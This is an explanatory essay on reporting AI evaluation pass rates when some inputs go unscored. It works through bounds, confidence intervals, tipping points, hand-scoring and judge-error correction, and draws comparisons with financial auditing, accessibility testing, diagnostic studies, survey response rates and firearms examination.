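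A larger test covered 330 merchants. For one of the two declared agents, 103 merchants had enough coverage to be ranked. Their median score was 89.0, with median lower and upper bounds of 86.0 and 89.6. Of the unknown checks outside the access group, across both agents, 62% were on pages the agent couldn't read, 16% were for pages the scanner didn't find, and 22% were on pages the scoring rules couldn't interpret. The median score therefore describes only the third or so of merchants whose sites were readable enough to rank.

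Under the current rules, six of the checks could return a pass or an unknown but never a failure, so deciding one of them could only raise the observed score. Without those checks, the average score among the 103 merchants would have been 87.7 instead of 89.0. The lower bound allows for the possibility that an unknown result hides a failure, but the observed score doesn't.

The researchers describe the weights and thresholds as proposals that nobody has yet validated against real purchases. Their company, Evolutionairy AI, has a commercial interest in assessing merchants. Neither point changes how the bounds are calculated, but the choice of weights affects every number used in the calculation.

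### Combining both kinds of uncertainty

The bounds of 85.5% and 95.5% are exact for the 1,000 inputs in the audit, provided the recorded verdicts are right. But a buyer usually wants to know about the larger population of inputs from which the auditor drew those 1,000, and for that population the bounds are estimates with sampling error.

The simplest way to allow for both the unscored inputs and sampling error is to take the lower Wilson limit for 855/1,000, which is 83.2%, and the upper Wilson limit for 955/1,000, which is 96.6%. This range is 13.4 points wide, with 10 points coming from the unscored inputs and 3.4 from sampling. An audit ten times as large, with the same proportions, would have a range from 84.8% to 95.9%, which is still about 11 points wide.

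This range is slightly wider than necessary because it is designed to contain both ends of the possible region at once, although there is only one true rate. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, propose a narrower interval designed to contain only that rate.

If the true rate is at the bottom of the region, meaning that every unscored input would have failed, the interval can miss it by starting too high. It will hardly ever miss it by ending too low, because the upper limit is about ten points away. The reverse is true at the top. Each end can therefore have a 5% chance of error instead of the usual 2.5%, which lowers the multiplier *z* from 1.96 to 1.645. With this value, Wilson's formula gives a range from 83.6% to 96.5%, about half a point narrower than before.

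The smaller multiplier doesn't work if hardly any inputs are unscored. The two ends of the region then almost coincide, and the interval can miss the true rate on either side. With no unscored inputs at all, a multiplier of 1.645 would produce an ordinary 90% interval. Imbens and Manski therefore adjust the multiplier to the width of the region. Let *w* be the distance between the bounds, *e* the larger of their two standard errors, and Φ(*x*) the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The multiplier *c* is the value that solves:

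Φ(*c* + *w*/*e*) − Φ(−*c*) = 0.95

In the running example, *w*/*e* is 0.10/0.0111, or about 9, and *c* is 1.645. If the audit had produced 950 passes, 45 failures and 5 unscored inputs, *w*/*e* would be about 0.7 and *c* would be about 1.72. If every input had been scored, *c* would be 1.96.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result depends on an unstated assumption about how precisely the data determine the region's width, and offered an alternative interval. The choice between his interval and Imbens and Manski's matters when the region is narrow compared with the sampling error. With 10% of inputs unscored, the region is nine standard errors wide, so the choice makes no practical difference.

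For most audits, the gain over the simple range isn't worth the extra explanation, because half a point is small next to the ten points that come from the missing verdicts.

### How many unscored inputs would have to pass?

A range from 83.2% to 96.6% is not much help to a buyer who requires 90%. A tipping point is more useful. It is the number of unscored inputs that would have to pass for the system to meet the requirement. The audit has 855 passes and needs 900, so at least 45 of the 100 unscored inputs must pass. As a rate, for a required pass rate *t*, an observed pass rate *s* and an unscored share *u*:

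tipping point = (*t* − (1 − *u*) × *s*) / *u* = (0.90 − 0.855) / 0.10 = 45%

This applies the requirement only to the 1,000 tested inputs. A stricter buyer might want the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 90%, to allow for sampling error as well. That requires 919 passes out of 1,000, so 64 of the unscored inputs would have to pass. The table gives both figures for several requirements.

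| Required pass rate | Unscored passes needed to reach it | Unscored passes needed for the whole interval to lie above it |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0 | 18 |
| 90% | 45 | 64 |
| 93% | 75 | 91 |
| 95% | 95 | Impossible |
| 96% | Impossible | Impossible |

Under Epstein's rule for clinical models, which uses a 95% threshold, the running example can't get a "pass" even if all 100 unscored inputs pass. If 81 or fewer of them pass, the system fails because the whole interval lies below 95%. If 82 or more pass, the result is undecided.

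Whether 45 passes out of 100 is likely depends on why the inputs went unscored. The tipping point lets people who know the reason debate one number instead of a range, though it doesn't show whether that number is likely.

### Hand-scoring some of the unscored inputs

The most direct way to reduce the uncertainty is to have a person score some of the unscored inputs, since a person can often judge a reply that the software couldn't. Suppose a person scores 40 of the 100 unscored inputs, chosen at random, and 24 pass. That is 60%, so the estimate for all 100 is 60 passes. Adding the 855 passes among the scored inputs gives 915 out of 1,000, or 91.5%.

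The 60% comes from only 40 inputs, so it has a standard error:

√(0.6 × 0.4/39 × (1 − 40/100)) = 0.061

The 39 is one less than the sample size, a standard correction for small samples. The factor (1 − 40/100) is included because the auditor knows the verdicts on 40 of the 100 inputs and is estimating only the other 60. If the person had scored all 100, this factor would be zero.

The 6.1-point standard error applies to a tenth of the audit, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.61 points. An approximate 95% interval for the 1,000 inputs is 91.5% ± 1.2 points, or 90.3% to 92.7%.

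A claim about the larger population also has to allow for the choice of the 1,000 inputs. Their standard error is √(0.915 × 0.085/1,000), or 0.88 points. The two sources of error combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.88² + 0.61²) = 1.07 points

That gives an interval from 89.4% to 93.6%. Reading 40 replies has narrowed the range from 13.4 points to 4.2. The system now appears to meet a 90% requirement on the tested inputs, but the evidence is not quite strong enough to conclude that it would do so on the larger population.

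The pass rate also has firm limits that don't depend on a standard error. At least 24 of the 100 inputs pass and at least 16 fail, so the rate for the full set must lie between 87.9% and 93.9%. The full set may still miss the 90% requirement, because meeting it takes at least 21 passes among the 60 inputs that nobody has scored. But if only 44 of the 100 would have passed, one too few to meet the requirement, a random 40 would contain 24 or more passes only about 1% of the time.

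The calculation depends on choosing the 40 replies at random. If the person scores the 40 shortest replies, or the first 40 in the log, the 60% may not apply to the rest. If the auditor knows that inputs went unscored for different reasons, such as unreadable grades and crashes, they can draw a separate random sample for each reason and weight the results by the number of inputs affected. The person also has to apply the same standard as the grader. To check this, the auditor can mix in some replies the grader has already scored, without identifying them, and compare the verdicts.

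Sometimes the person can't reach a verdict either. Suppose 24 of the 40 replies pass, 11 fail and 5 remain unclear. Counting the 5 first as failures and then as passes gives a pass rate between 60% and 72.5% among the unscored inputs, and between 91.5% and 92.75% overall, before allowing for sampling error. The overall range is now 1.25 points wide, compared with the 10 points that came from the 100 unscored inputs.

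How many unscored inputs to hand-score can depend on the decision the pass rate will inform. If about 60% of the unscored inputs pass, scoring 20 of them leaves an error of 1.0 point in the rate for the 1,000 inputs, and scoring 80 leaves 0.25 points. With 80 scored, most of the uncertainty in a claim about the larger population already comes from the choice of the 1,000 inputs, so further hand-scoring does little to improve that claim.

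### What imputation and reweighting assume

When nobody can score the remaining inputs by hand, an auditor can estimate their results from the scored ones. Imputation fills in each missing verdict with a prediction. Reweighting instead gives more weight to scored inputs that resemble the unscored ones.

Suppose 800 of the 1,000 replies in the running example were short and 200 were long, with 50 of each unscored.

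| Length of reply | All inputs | Scored | Passed | Pass rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 800 | 750 | 735 | 98% |
| Long | 200 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 855 | 95% |

Imputation applies each group's pass rate to the unscored replies in that group. This gives an estimated 49 passes among the unscored short replies and 40 among the long ones, for a total of 944 out of 1,000, or 94.4%. Reweighting counts each scored short reply as 800/750 of a reply and each scored long one as 200/150, which also gives 944. Both methods correct for long replies going unscored more often.

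They also share the assumption that replies of the same length pass at the same rate whether or not the scorer could judge them. Statisticians call this "missing at random". The name is misleading because the chance of a score being missing can depend on anything the auditor has recorded, here the length of the reply. Leaving out the unscored inputs requires the stronger assumption that they pass at the same rate as the scored ones overall. *Partial Identification* shows that such an assumption reduces the range between the bounds to a single point.

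The scored replies can't show whether the assumption is true. In this example, the two methods predict that 89 of the 100 unscored inputs would pass. If only 60% of the hand-scored sample passed, the prediction was much too high, and the unscored replies passed less often than scored replies of the same length. Recording more about each reply, such as its topic or language, makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it. Reweighting also can't help with a group in which nothing was scored, because there are no verdicts to give more weight to. Imputation can fill in such a group only by using verdicts from other groups.

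Both methods can also produce a confidence interval, but it still depends on the assumption. An auditor who reports 94.4% should give the missingness bounds next to it, so that readers can see how much of the precision came from the data.

### Correcting the verdicts the grader did give

None of these methods allows for a grader that gives the wrong verdict. The correction for that is separate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from two error rates. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of good replies that the grader passes. Specificity, *q*₀, is the share of bad replies that it fails. If *s* is the observed pass rate, then:

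corrected pass rate = (*s* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose the grader in the running example passes every good reply but fails only half of the bad ones. The corrected rate is then (0.95 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.5 + 1 − 1), or 90%. If 810 of the 900 scored replies were good and 90 were bad, the grader would pass all 810 and half of the 90, which makes 855, or 95% of the 900.

The error doesn't always inflate the pass rate. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that passes 90% of good replies and wrongly passes 30% of bad ones. This grader overstates the pass rate when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%, because a better system produces more good replies for the grader to reject by mistake.

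The auditor has to estimate both error rates from a calibration set, which consists of replies that both people and the grader have judged. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval adds the uncertainty of those two estimates to the sampling error of the pass rate. If the rates in the example came from 100 good replies and 100 bad ones, their formula would give an interval from about 86.4% to 96.2%. That interval is almost ten points wide, compared with less than three for the uncorrected rate's interval. The correction removes a bias but needs a large calibration set to be precise.

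All of this applies only to the 900 scored inputs, because an unscored input has no verdict to correct. The method assumes that the grader returns a verdict on every item, and the error rates describe replies it could judge. Counting the 100 unscored inputs as failures and then applying the formula to 85.5% would wrongly give 71%, because the formula would treat the missing verdicts as real and adjust them for an error the grader never made.

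The scored inputs should be corrected before the unscored ones are added. The correction gives 810 good replies out of 900. With the 100 unscored inputs included, the missingness bounds become 81.0% and 91.0%, still 10 points apart but 4.5 points lower than before. Adding the hand-scored estimate of 60 passes gives 870 out of 1,000, or 87.0%. The tipping point for a 90% requirement rises from 45 passes among the 100 unscored inputs to 90.

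An audit can count its missing verdicts carefully and still contain many wrong ones. In the merchant benchmark, an AI model re-rated 192 verdicts on price, delivery and refund terms and agreed with the scoring rules on 120 of them (62%). The sample was chosen to cover different types of verdict, so 62% is not the accuracy of the whole benchmark, and no person has reviewed the disagreements. The researchers estimate that fixing the errors the model identified would raise the average score for those terms by one to three points. The median bounds for the ranked merchants, 86.0 and 89.6, do not account for such errors.

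## How do auditors and scientists report what they could not assess?

Accountants, doctors, pollsters and forensic examiners also encounter cases they can't assess. Most of these professions have written rules for reporting such cases, but the rules differ. A financial auditor may have to count a lost invoice as an error, while studies of firearms examiners rarely count "I can't tell" as one. Much of the difference depends on who made the case impossible to assess and how the reader will use the result.

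### Untestable items in a financial audit

A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain material misstatements, which are errors large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Examining every transaction is seldom worth the cost, so auditors test a sample. International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530 sets the rules for sampling. The UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025), has one rule for items that the test doesn't apply to and another for items that the auditor can't test. AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, uses the same wording for both rules.

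If the test doesn't apply to a selected item, the auditor tests a replacement. For example, an auditor who is checking that someone authorised each payment may select a cheque that the company voided. The auditor has to be satisfied that the company voided it properly, and then picks another item. This keeps the sample the same size and prevents the company from keeping a problematic cheque out of the test just by calling it void.

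If the test does apply but the auditor can't carry it out, perhaps because the company has lost the documents, the auditor looks for another way to get the evidence. For example, auditors often write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe. If a customer doesn't reply, the auditor can look for later payments from that customer, with evidence of where the money came from and which invoices it settled. If no suitable alternative works, the auditor counts the item against the company, as a deviation in a test of controls (which checks whether staff follow the company's own safeguards) or as a misstatement in a test of details (which checks the amounts themselves).

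The US rules are in *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. For tests of controls they are almost the same, except that the auditor should "ordinarily" count an untestable item as a deviation. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% tests 60 items. With no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. With two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high, so two untestable items could be enough to change the conclusion.

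Suppose 58 of the 60 payments have a proper approval form and the other two forms are missing. An auditor who dropped those two would find no deviations in 58 payments and would probably rely on the control. Counting them as deviations gives two in 60, which is too many for the auditor to rely on it. The stricter reading is justified statistically because, if the true deviation rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would have no deviations only about 5% of the time but two or fewer about 42% of the time.

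Under the PCAOB's approach to tests of details, which differs from ISA 530's, the auditor considers whether counting the unexamined items as misstated would change the conclusion. If it wouldn't, the auditor doesn't need to examine them. Otherwise, the auditor should consider alternative procedures that would provide enough evidence.

A few missing items can easily change the conclusion, because each one stands for many others. Suppose an account of $1 million is made up of 1,000 items, and the auditor can tolerate misstatements of $50,000. The auditor tests every twentieth item, 50 in all, and finds $500 of errors, which projects to $10,000 for the whole account. If two invoices of $1,000 are also missing from the sample and the auditor counts both as entirely wrong, they add $2,000 to the errors in the sample and $40,000 to the projection. The total then reaches the $50,000 limit, so the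 auditor has to look for other evidence. This is the same reasoning as a tipping point, applied before anyone spends time on the missing cases.

Auditors also have to ask why they couldn't test an item. Under the US standard, the auditor considers what the reason implies about the risk of fraud, the integrity of managers and employees, and the rest of the audit. Two payment forms may be missing because someone was careless or because someone didn't want the auditor to see those payments. The same question applies when a grader leaves inputs unscored.

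ISA 530 allows an auditor to dismiss an awkward result as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and the auditor must do extra work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the problem doesn't affect the rest of the population. Someone who wants to exclude 100 inputs because of a network fault would have to meet a similar standard, for instance by showing from the logs that the outage hit a block of consecutive inputs, regardless of their content.

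None of these rules is about to change directly. The PCAOB's next amendment to AS 2315, effective on 15 December 2026, changes only a paragraph on errors that don't come from sampling. In August, the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revising the three standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, but not ISA 530. The proposals also include conforming amendments, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects*.

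### Missing evidence and the auditor's opinion

Sometimes the auditor lacks evidence about a whole part of the business. The company's records may have burned, or a government may have seized them. The auditor then has to decide whether to change the opinion at the front of the accounts, which is the part most readers look at. The rules are in ISA 705, and IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, the text as published by South Africa's audit regulator, sums them up in a table much like this one:

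| Reason for changing the opinion | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for a specified matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. An effect is "pervasive" if it isn't confined to particular items, if it could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) still uses this definition.

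Suppose a company appoints its auditor after the year-end stock count, and no other procedure can make up for the auditor not having watched it. The auditor gives a qualified opinion if stock is a modest share of the company's assets, and disclaims an opinion if stock is nearly all of them. No numerical cut-off separates the two cases, so the auditor has to judge how much could be wrong, which is harder than counting what is missing.

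The table's two rows matter more for automated audits than its two columns. ISA 530 treats an invoice the auditor can't test as misstated, but ISA 705 doesn't do the same for a large part of the accounts, where the worst possible result is a disclaimer rather than an adverse opinion. So auditors count unknowns as failures in their calculations but don't report them publicly as failures. An AI auditor could do the same by using 85.5% to decide whether the system meets a threshold, without reporting 145 failures.

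The wording of the opinion must also distinguish a misstatement from a lack of evidence. The opinion holds "except for the effects" of a misstatement the auditor found, but "except for the possible effects" of a matter the auditor lacked evidence to assess. Auditors may not use softer phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough. The auditor must also explain why the evidence was unavailable, in a section right next to the opinion.

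A disclaimer restricts what else can go in the report. The auditor can't disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole and then give a clean opinion on one element of them in the same report, since that would contradict the disclaimer. The report normally can't discuss "key audit matters", the issues that took most of the auditor's attention, either, because readers might then find the accounts more credible than they should. An evaluation report that states that most of its safety results are missing and then highlights a 99% pass rate on one category would violate at least the spirit of both rules.

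Auditors also have rules for when a company causes the gap itself, for example by stopping the auditor from contacting customers. The auditor asks the managers to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells those who oversee the managers and looks for alternative evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where the law allows it and disclaims an opinion where it doesn't. Outside evaluators of AI systems can face a similar restriction when a developer limits which records they may see. A report that gave only the number of unscored inputs would not show that somebody chose to leave them unscored.

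### Five outcomes for a web page

Accessibility testers check whether people with disabilities can use a website. Software can, for example, find images with no text description, but it can't always judge whether a description is good. So testers needed a way to record that a check had run but hadn't settled the question.

The *Evaluation and Report Language (EARL) 1.0 Schema*, from the web standards consortium W3C, defines five outcomes for a test. The last column of the table applies them to a version of the running example with 1,050 inputs, 50 of which are not applicable. Of the 100 unscored inputs, 60 have unreadable grades and 40 hit a crash before the grader ran.

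| EARL outcome | Meaning | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | The subject passed the test | 855 |
| Failed | The subject failed the test | 45 |
| Cannot tell | It is unclear whether the subject passed or failed | 60 |
| Inapplicable | The test does not apply to the subject | 50 |
| Untested | Nobody has carried out the test | 40 |

"Cannot tell" and "untested" inputs both count as unscored, but they need different follow-up. W3C explains that "cannot tell" usually means an automated test needs human judgement to reach a definite decision, so a person should review those 60 inputs. For the 40 untested inputs, running the software again may be enough.

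EARL also has a field for who or what ran the test, and another for whether the test was automatic, manual or a mixture. Together with the outcome, these fields give a fairly complete record of a missing verdict, showing for example that a particular grader ran automatically and could not determine whether the input passed. A tool can define its own outcomes, but should assign each to one of the five types. One of W3C's examples is a "warning" that counts as a type of pass. Because the report identifies these warnings, a reader who disagrees with counting them as passes can reclassify them.

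W3C's newer format for writing accessibility tests, *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026), has only three outcomes. A part of the page passes a rule if it meets every expectation and fails if it doesn't, and the rule is inapplicable if the page contains nothing to test. The format has no "cannot tell" outcome because it defines the correct outcome rather than what a particular tester could determine. A tester who applies the whole rule should always reach one of the three, but software that can apply only part of it still needs a way to report what it could not assess.

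When text is printed over a photograph, an accessibility checker may be unable to work out the colour behind each letter, so it can't calculate whether the contrast is high enough. Testing tools vary in how prominently they display unfinished checks like this one. Axe-core, a widely used open-source checker made by Deque, sorts its results into passes, violations, inapplicable rules and "incomplete" checks, which need a person. The incomplete list is hard to overlook if someone reads the full output. Google's Lighthouse scores each page's accessibility out of 100 and lists some further checks for a person to carry out. These don't affect the score, so a page can get 100 before anyone has done them. Google warns users that automated tests catch only some problems, but people who quote the score tend to leave the warning out.

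EARL never became a full standard. W3C published it as a working group note because the group's charter had ended and too few tools had implemented it. The vocabulary is still useful, but its history suggests that defining "cannot tell" is easier than getting tool makers to report it in a common format.

### Indeterminate results in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers face the problem when they measure a test's accuracy. They give the new test, called the index test, to a group of people and compare the results with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. Some results are neither positive nor negative, and both measures depend on how researchers count them.

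*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is a checklist of 30 items that reports of diagnostic accuracy studies should include. One item covers how the researchers handled indeterminate results on either the index test or the reference standard, and another covers how they handled missing data. Reports should also include a diagram that follows participants through the study and a table of the index test results against the reference standard results. The checklist doesn't require a particular way of handling indeterminate results, so a study can drop them and still comply, as long as it reports doing so.

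The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and 200 of them have the disease.

| Test result | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 160 | 40 |
| Indeterminate | 20 | 40 |
| Negative | 20 | 720 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

There are at least four ways to turn this into an accuracy figure:

| Treatment of indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
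|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 160/180 = 88.9% | 720/760 = 94.7% |
| Count them as positive | 180/200 = 90.0% | 720/800 = 90.0% |
| Count them as negative | 160/200 = 80.0% | 760/800 = 95.0% |
| Count them as wrong | 160/200 = 80.0% | 720/800 = 90.0% |

Leaving out the 60 people whose results were unclear gives a figure close to the best for both measures at once. No clinic could achieve that with everyone who walks in, because it has to do something with those 60. If it sends them all for further tests, it is in effect treating them as positive, so it finds more of the sick people but also worries 40 healthy ones. If it sends them home, it avoids worrying those 40 but misses the sick people among the 60.

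The last row comes from a method that Schuetz and colleagues proposed in the *BMJ* in 2012 and called "intention to diagnose", after the intention-to-treat rule in clinical trials. The method is deliberately harsh, counting an unreadable result as a missed case in a sick person and as a false alarm in a healthy one. A clinic that handled every indeterminate result the same way would exceed 80% sensitivity or 90% specificity, though it couldn't know in advance what each patient needed. The argument for the method is that a test that gives no answer helps neither sick nor healthy patients.

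The reason for the missing result matters here too. Shinkins and colleagues, also in the *BMJ* (2013), separated invalid results, where the test didn't work, from valid results that fall between the positive and negative ranges. A doctor can retake a spoiled blood sample, but a borderline reading is information about the patient, and repeating the test may well produce another borderline result. There is much the same difference between a grader that crashes and one that reads a reply properly but can't decide.

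The checklist also applies more directly, because a grader is itself a kind of diagnostic test, with human judgements as its reference standard. An auditor who measures a grader's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set will usually find some replies the grader couldn't score, and perhaps others on which the human judges couldn't agree. Dropping both kinds makes the grader look more accurate than it is across all replies, and the auditor may then use the understated error rates to correct the pass rate.

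### Survey cases that may not belong in the sample

Pollsters have an extra difficulty when they survey households from a list of phone numbers, because some numbers belong to businesses or are out of service. When nobody answers, the pollster often doesn't know whether a household didn't respond or the number didn't belong in the survey at all.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) sets out how to calculate response rates in its *Standard Definitions*, now in a tenth edition (2023). There are six formulas. Three of them count only complete interviews as responses, and the other three add partial ones. Leaving partial interviews aside, the formulas differ in how they treat cases of unknown eligibility. Let *I* be the number of interviews, *N* the number of eligible households without one, *U* the number of unknown cases and *e* the estimated share of unknown cases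 that are eligible. Then:

response rate = *I* / (*I* + *N* + *e* × *U*)

Suppose a pollster calls 1,000 phone numbers. The pollster completes 300 interviews, another 300 eligible households refuse or never answer, 200 numbers are ineligible, and the eligibility of the remaining 200 is unknown.

| AAPOR formula | Unknown cases | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response Rate 1 | All eligible (*e* = 1) | 300/800 = 37.5% |
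| Response Rate 3 | Estimated share eligible (here *e* = 0.75) | 300/750 = 40.0% |
| Response Rate 5 | None eligible (*e* = 0) | 300/600 = 50.0% |

The 0.75 comes from the 800 cases the pollster resolved, 600 of which were eligible. This method is common, although the unresolved numbers may be less likely than the resolved ones to belong to real households. AAPOR tells researchers to base *e* on the best available evidence, to explain where it came from, and not to choose a value to raise the response rate. Response Rate 5 is acceptable only if there are no unknown cases or there is good reason to think none of them is eligible.

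A response rate is closer to scoring coverage than to a pass rate, since it measures how many answers the pollster got, not what they were. AAPOR's approach helps when an auditor can't tell whether a criterion applied to an input. Suppose an auditor started with 1,050 inputs, scored 900, set 50 aside as not applicable, and never established whether the criterion applied to the other 100. Scoring coverage is 90% if the criterion applied to all 100 and 100% if it applied to none. Among the resolved inputs, the criterion applied to 900 out of 950, or 94.7%. If the same share holds for the unresolved inputs, coverage is 900/994.7, or 90.5%.

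The last calculation assumes that the unresolved inputs resemble the resolved ones. But an auditor who reported 100% coverage would be making a convenient and much stronger assumption.

### Inconclusive answers in firearms comparison

When a gun fires, it leaves marks on the cartridge case. Firearms examiners compare these marks to decide whether two cases came from the same gun. They can report an identification (the same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. Courts want to know how often examiners wrongly report an identification, because that mistake can help convict an innocent person.

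The Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran one of the best-known tests. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (2014), Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues sent cartridge cases to 218 examiners. Each examiner made 15 comparisons, five of cases from the same gun and ten of cases from different guns, without knowing how many there were of each.

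| Examiner's answer | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |
| Total | 1,090 | 2,178 |

(Ten comparisons for each of 218 examiners would be 2,180, so the counts for different guns are two short.)

The false-positive rate is the share of different-gun comparisons in which the examiner reported an identification. There were 22 of these errors, but the denominator is open to argument:

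| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Keep them in the denominator, but not as errors | 22/2,178 = 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22/1,443 = 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757/2,178 = 34.8% |

Baldwin and colleagues used the first denominator. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which reviewed forensic methods for the US government, left out the inconclusive answers and used 1.5%. That figure makes sense for a juror who has heard an examiner report an identification, because an inconclusive comparison wouldn't have been presented as a match. The council also noted that five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, so neither average describes a typical examiner well.

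Keeping every case in the denominator was cautious in the last two examples, but here it produces the lowest of the three error rates, because inconclusive answers add to the denominator without counting as errors. Crashed attempts at a dangerous task lower the measured success rate in the same way when an auditor counts them as the model's failures.

In *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* (2020), Dror and Scurich criticize both of the lower figures. They argue that an inconclusive answer can itself be a mistake. If the marks contain enough information to tell two guns apart, an examiner who reports "inconclusive" is wrong, just as an examiner who reports an identification from poor marks is wrong even if the guess turns out to be right. They also object to the incentive to answer "inconclusive". An examiner who gave that answer to every comparison in such a study would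 finish with no errors, and one who knows it is a test may give it more readily than in real casework. They propose working out which comparisons really can't be decided, by asking a panel of experts or looking at how most participants answered, and marking the answers accordingly.

Defenders of the inconclusive answer reply that it can't be wrong, because it asserts neither that two cartridge cases came from the same gun nor that they came from different ones. Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021) make a version of this argument in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*. There is also a practical argument, which is that guns sometimes leave poor marks, and an examiner who loses points for admitting this will start to guess. In a criminal court, a wrong identification is far worse than no answer.

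I think the counts weaken both sides' arguments. Examiners were inconclusive on 33.7% of the different-gun comparisons but only 1.0% of the same-gun ones. If poor marks were the main cause, the two rates should be much closer, since every comparison used the same type of pistol and ammunition. The rules examiners work under are a more likely explanation. Some laboratories don't allow an elimination when two guns share general features such as the shape of the firing pin, even if the finer marks look very different. Their examiners would report "inconclusive" for two guns that an examiner elsewhere would confidently eliminate.

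This weakens the defence that these answers simply reflect a lack of information. 34.8% is also a very poor estimate of how often examiners would wrongly accuse someone, because many of the 735 answers were probably close to eliminations. Examiners in this study answered "inconclusive" about 33 times as often when the guns were different, so a juror who heard that answer should have leaned towards thinking the guns were different. Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas (2021) raise this asymmetry in *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*.

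Of the 1,097 identifications in the study, 22 were wrong, or 2.0%. This figure doesn't depend on the inconclusive answers, but it does depend on the mix of comparisons. The study had twice as many different-gun pairs as same-gun pairs, and nobody knows the ratio in real cases.

More recently, Swofford and colleagues, in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (2024), suggest judging an inconclusive answer as appropriate or inappropriate, depending on whether the examiner followed the method, rather than as correct or incorrect. How well the method tells guns apart is a separate question, which they would answer from the full table of results. This seems right to me, but it requires a method precise enough for someone else to check whether the examiner followed it.

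### Where the comparison with automated audits breaks down

These fields have different rules but share some practices. They separate cases that don't belong in the sample, such as a voided cheque, a business phone number or a page with nothing to test, from cases nobody could assess. They tend to ask for the reason for a gap as well as its size. Standards that let practitioners choose how to treat missing cases, such as STARD's and AAPOR's, also call for them to disclose the choice.

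The rule from financial auditing is the hardest to adopt in full. Under ISA 530, auditors treat an item they could not test as a misstatement only after trying, or at least looking for, a suitable alternative procedure. Most evaluation software has no such step, so immediately counting an unscored input as a failure would be stricter than ISA 530.

However, a reply that a grader failed to score is usually still in the log, where a second grader or a person can read it, whereas an accountant can't read a lost invoice. This alternative procedure often takes little effort, so someone who leaves 100 saved replies unscored has a weaker excuse than an accountant whose client's records were destroyed.

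Financial audits also differ from AI audits in who controls the evidence that goes missing. A company keeps its own records, so counting missing ones against it gives it a reason to look after them. The developer of an AI system doesn't normally control an outside auditor's grader, so it can't fix the grader crashes that are counted as failures. But many developers audit their own systems. They then control the tested system, the grader and the logs, so the accountants' presumption seems much fairer.

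The firearms dispute applies to automated audits only where the grader can choose whether to give a score. An examiner who decides that the marks aren't good enough is making a judgement, which another examiner can question. A crash or a truncated output involves no such judgement. But if an auditor's instructions let the grader answer "cannot determine", Dror and Scurich's objection applies in full. The grader may give that answer for replies that a person could easily judge, and the auditor can estimate how often this happens by having a person review some of the replies marked "cannot determine".

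## What do AI evaluation guidance and published reports disclose now?

Guidance for AI evaluators concentrates on confidence intervals, methods and record-keeping. Unlike the rules for accountants and pollsters, it seldom calls for reporting how many inputs got no verdict. Some researchers publish that number anyway, often in an appendix.

### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide to automated evaluation for outside evaluators, who test models built by other organisations. The guide warns that summary statistics such as mean accuracy are not enough by themselves. It tells evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's work and the grader's assessments, and to record the model version, code and scoring settings. It also says that when something looks wrong, they should read the transcripts and sort the failures,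 such as formatting errors and refusals, into categories they can track across runs.

An evaluator who did all this in the running example would know what had happened to each of the 100 unscored inputs. Readers might not, because the network asks evaluators to retain their logs, not to publish them. It also asks evaluators to report a measure of uncertainty with their results, such as a standard error or a confidence interval. "95.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.4% to 96.2%" would meet that request. In its advice on designing, running and debugging an evaluation, the network does not ask evaluators to report how many inputs went unscored, why, or how the pass rate treats them.

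The guide's scope is part of the explanation. The network leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of a model's safeguards, and most questions specific to AI agents. Missing verdicts are a particular risk in safeguard tests, where graders refuse to score harmful material, and in agent tests, where the test environments crash.

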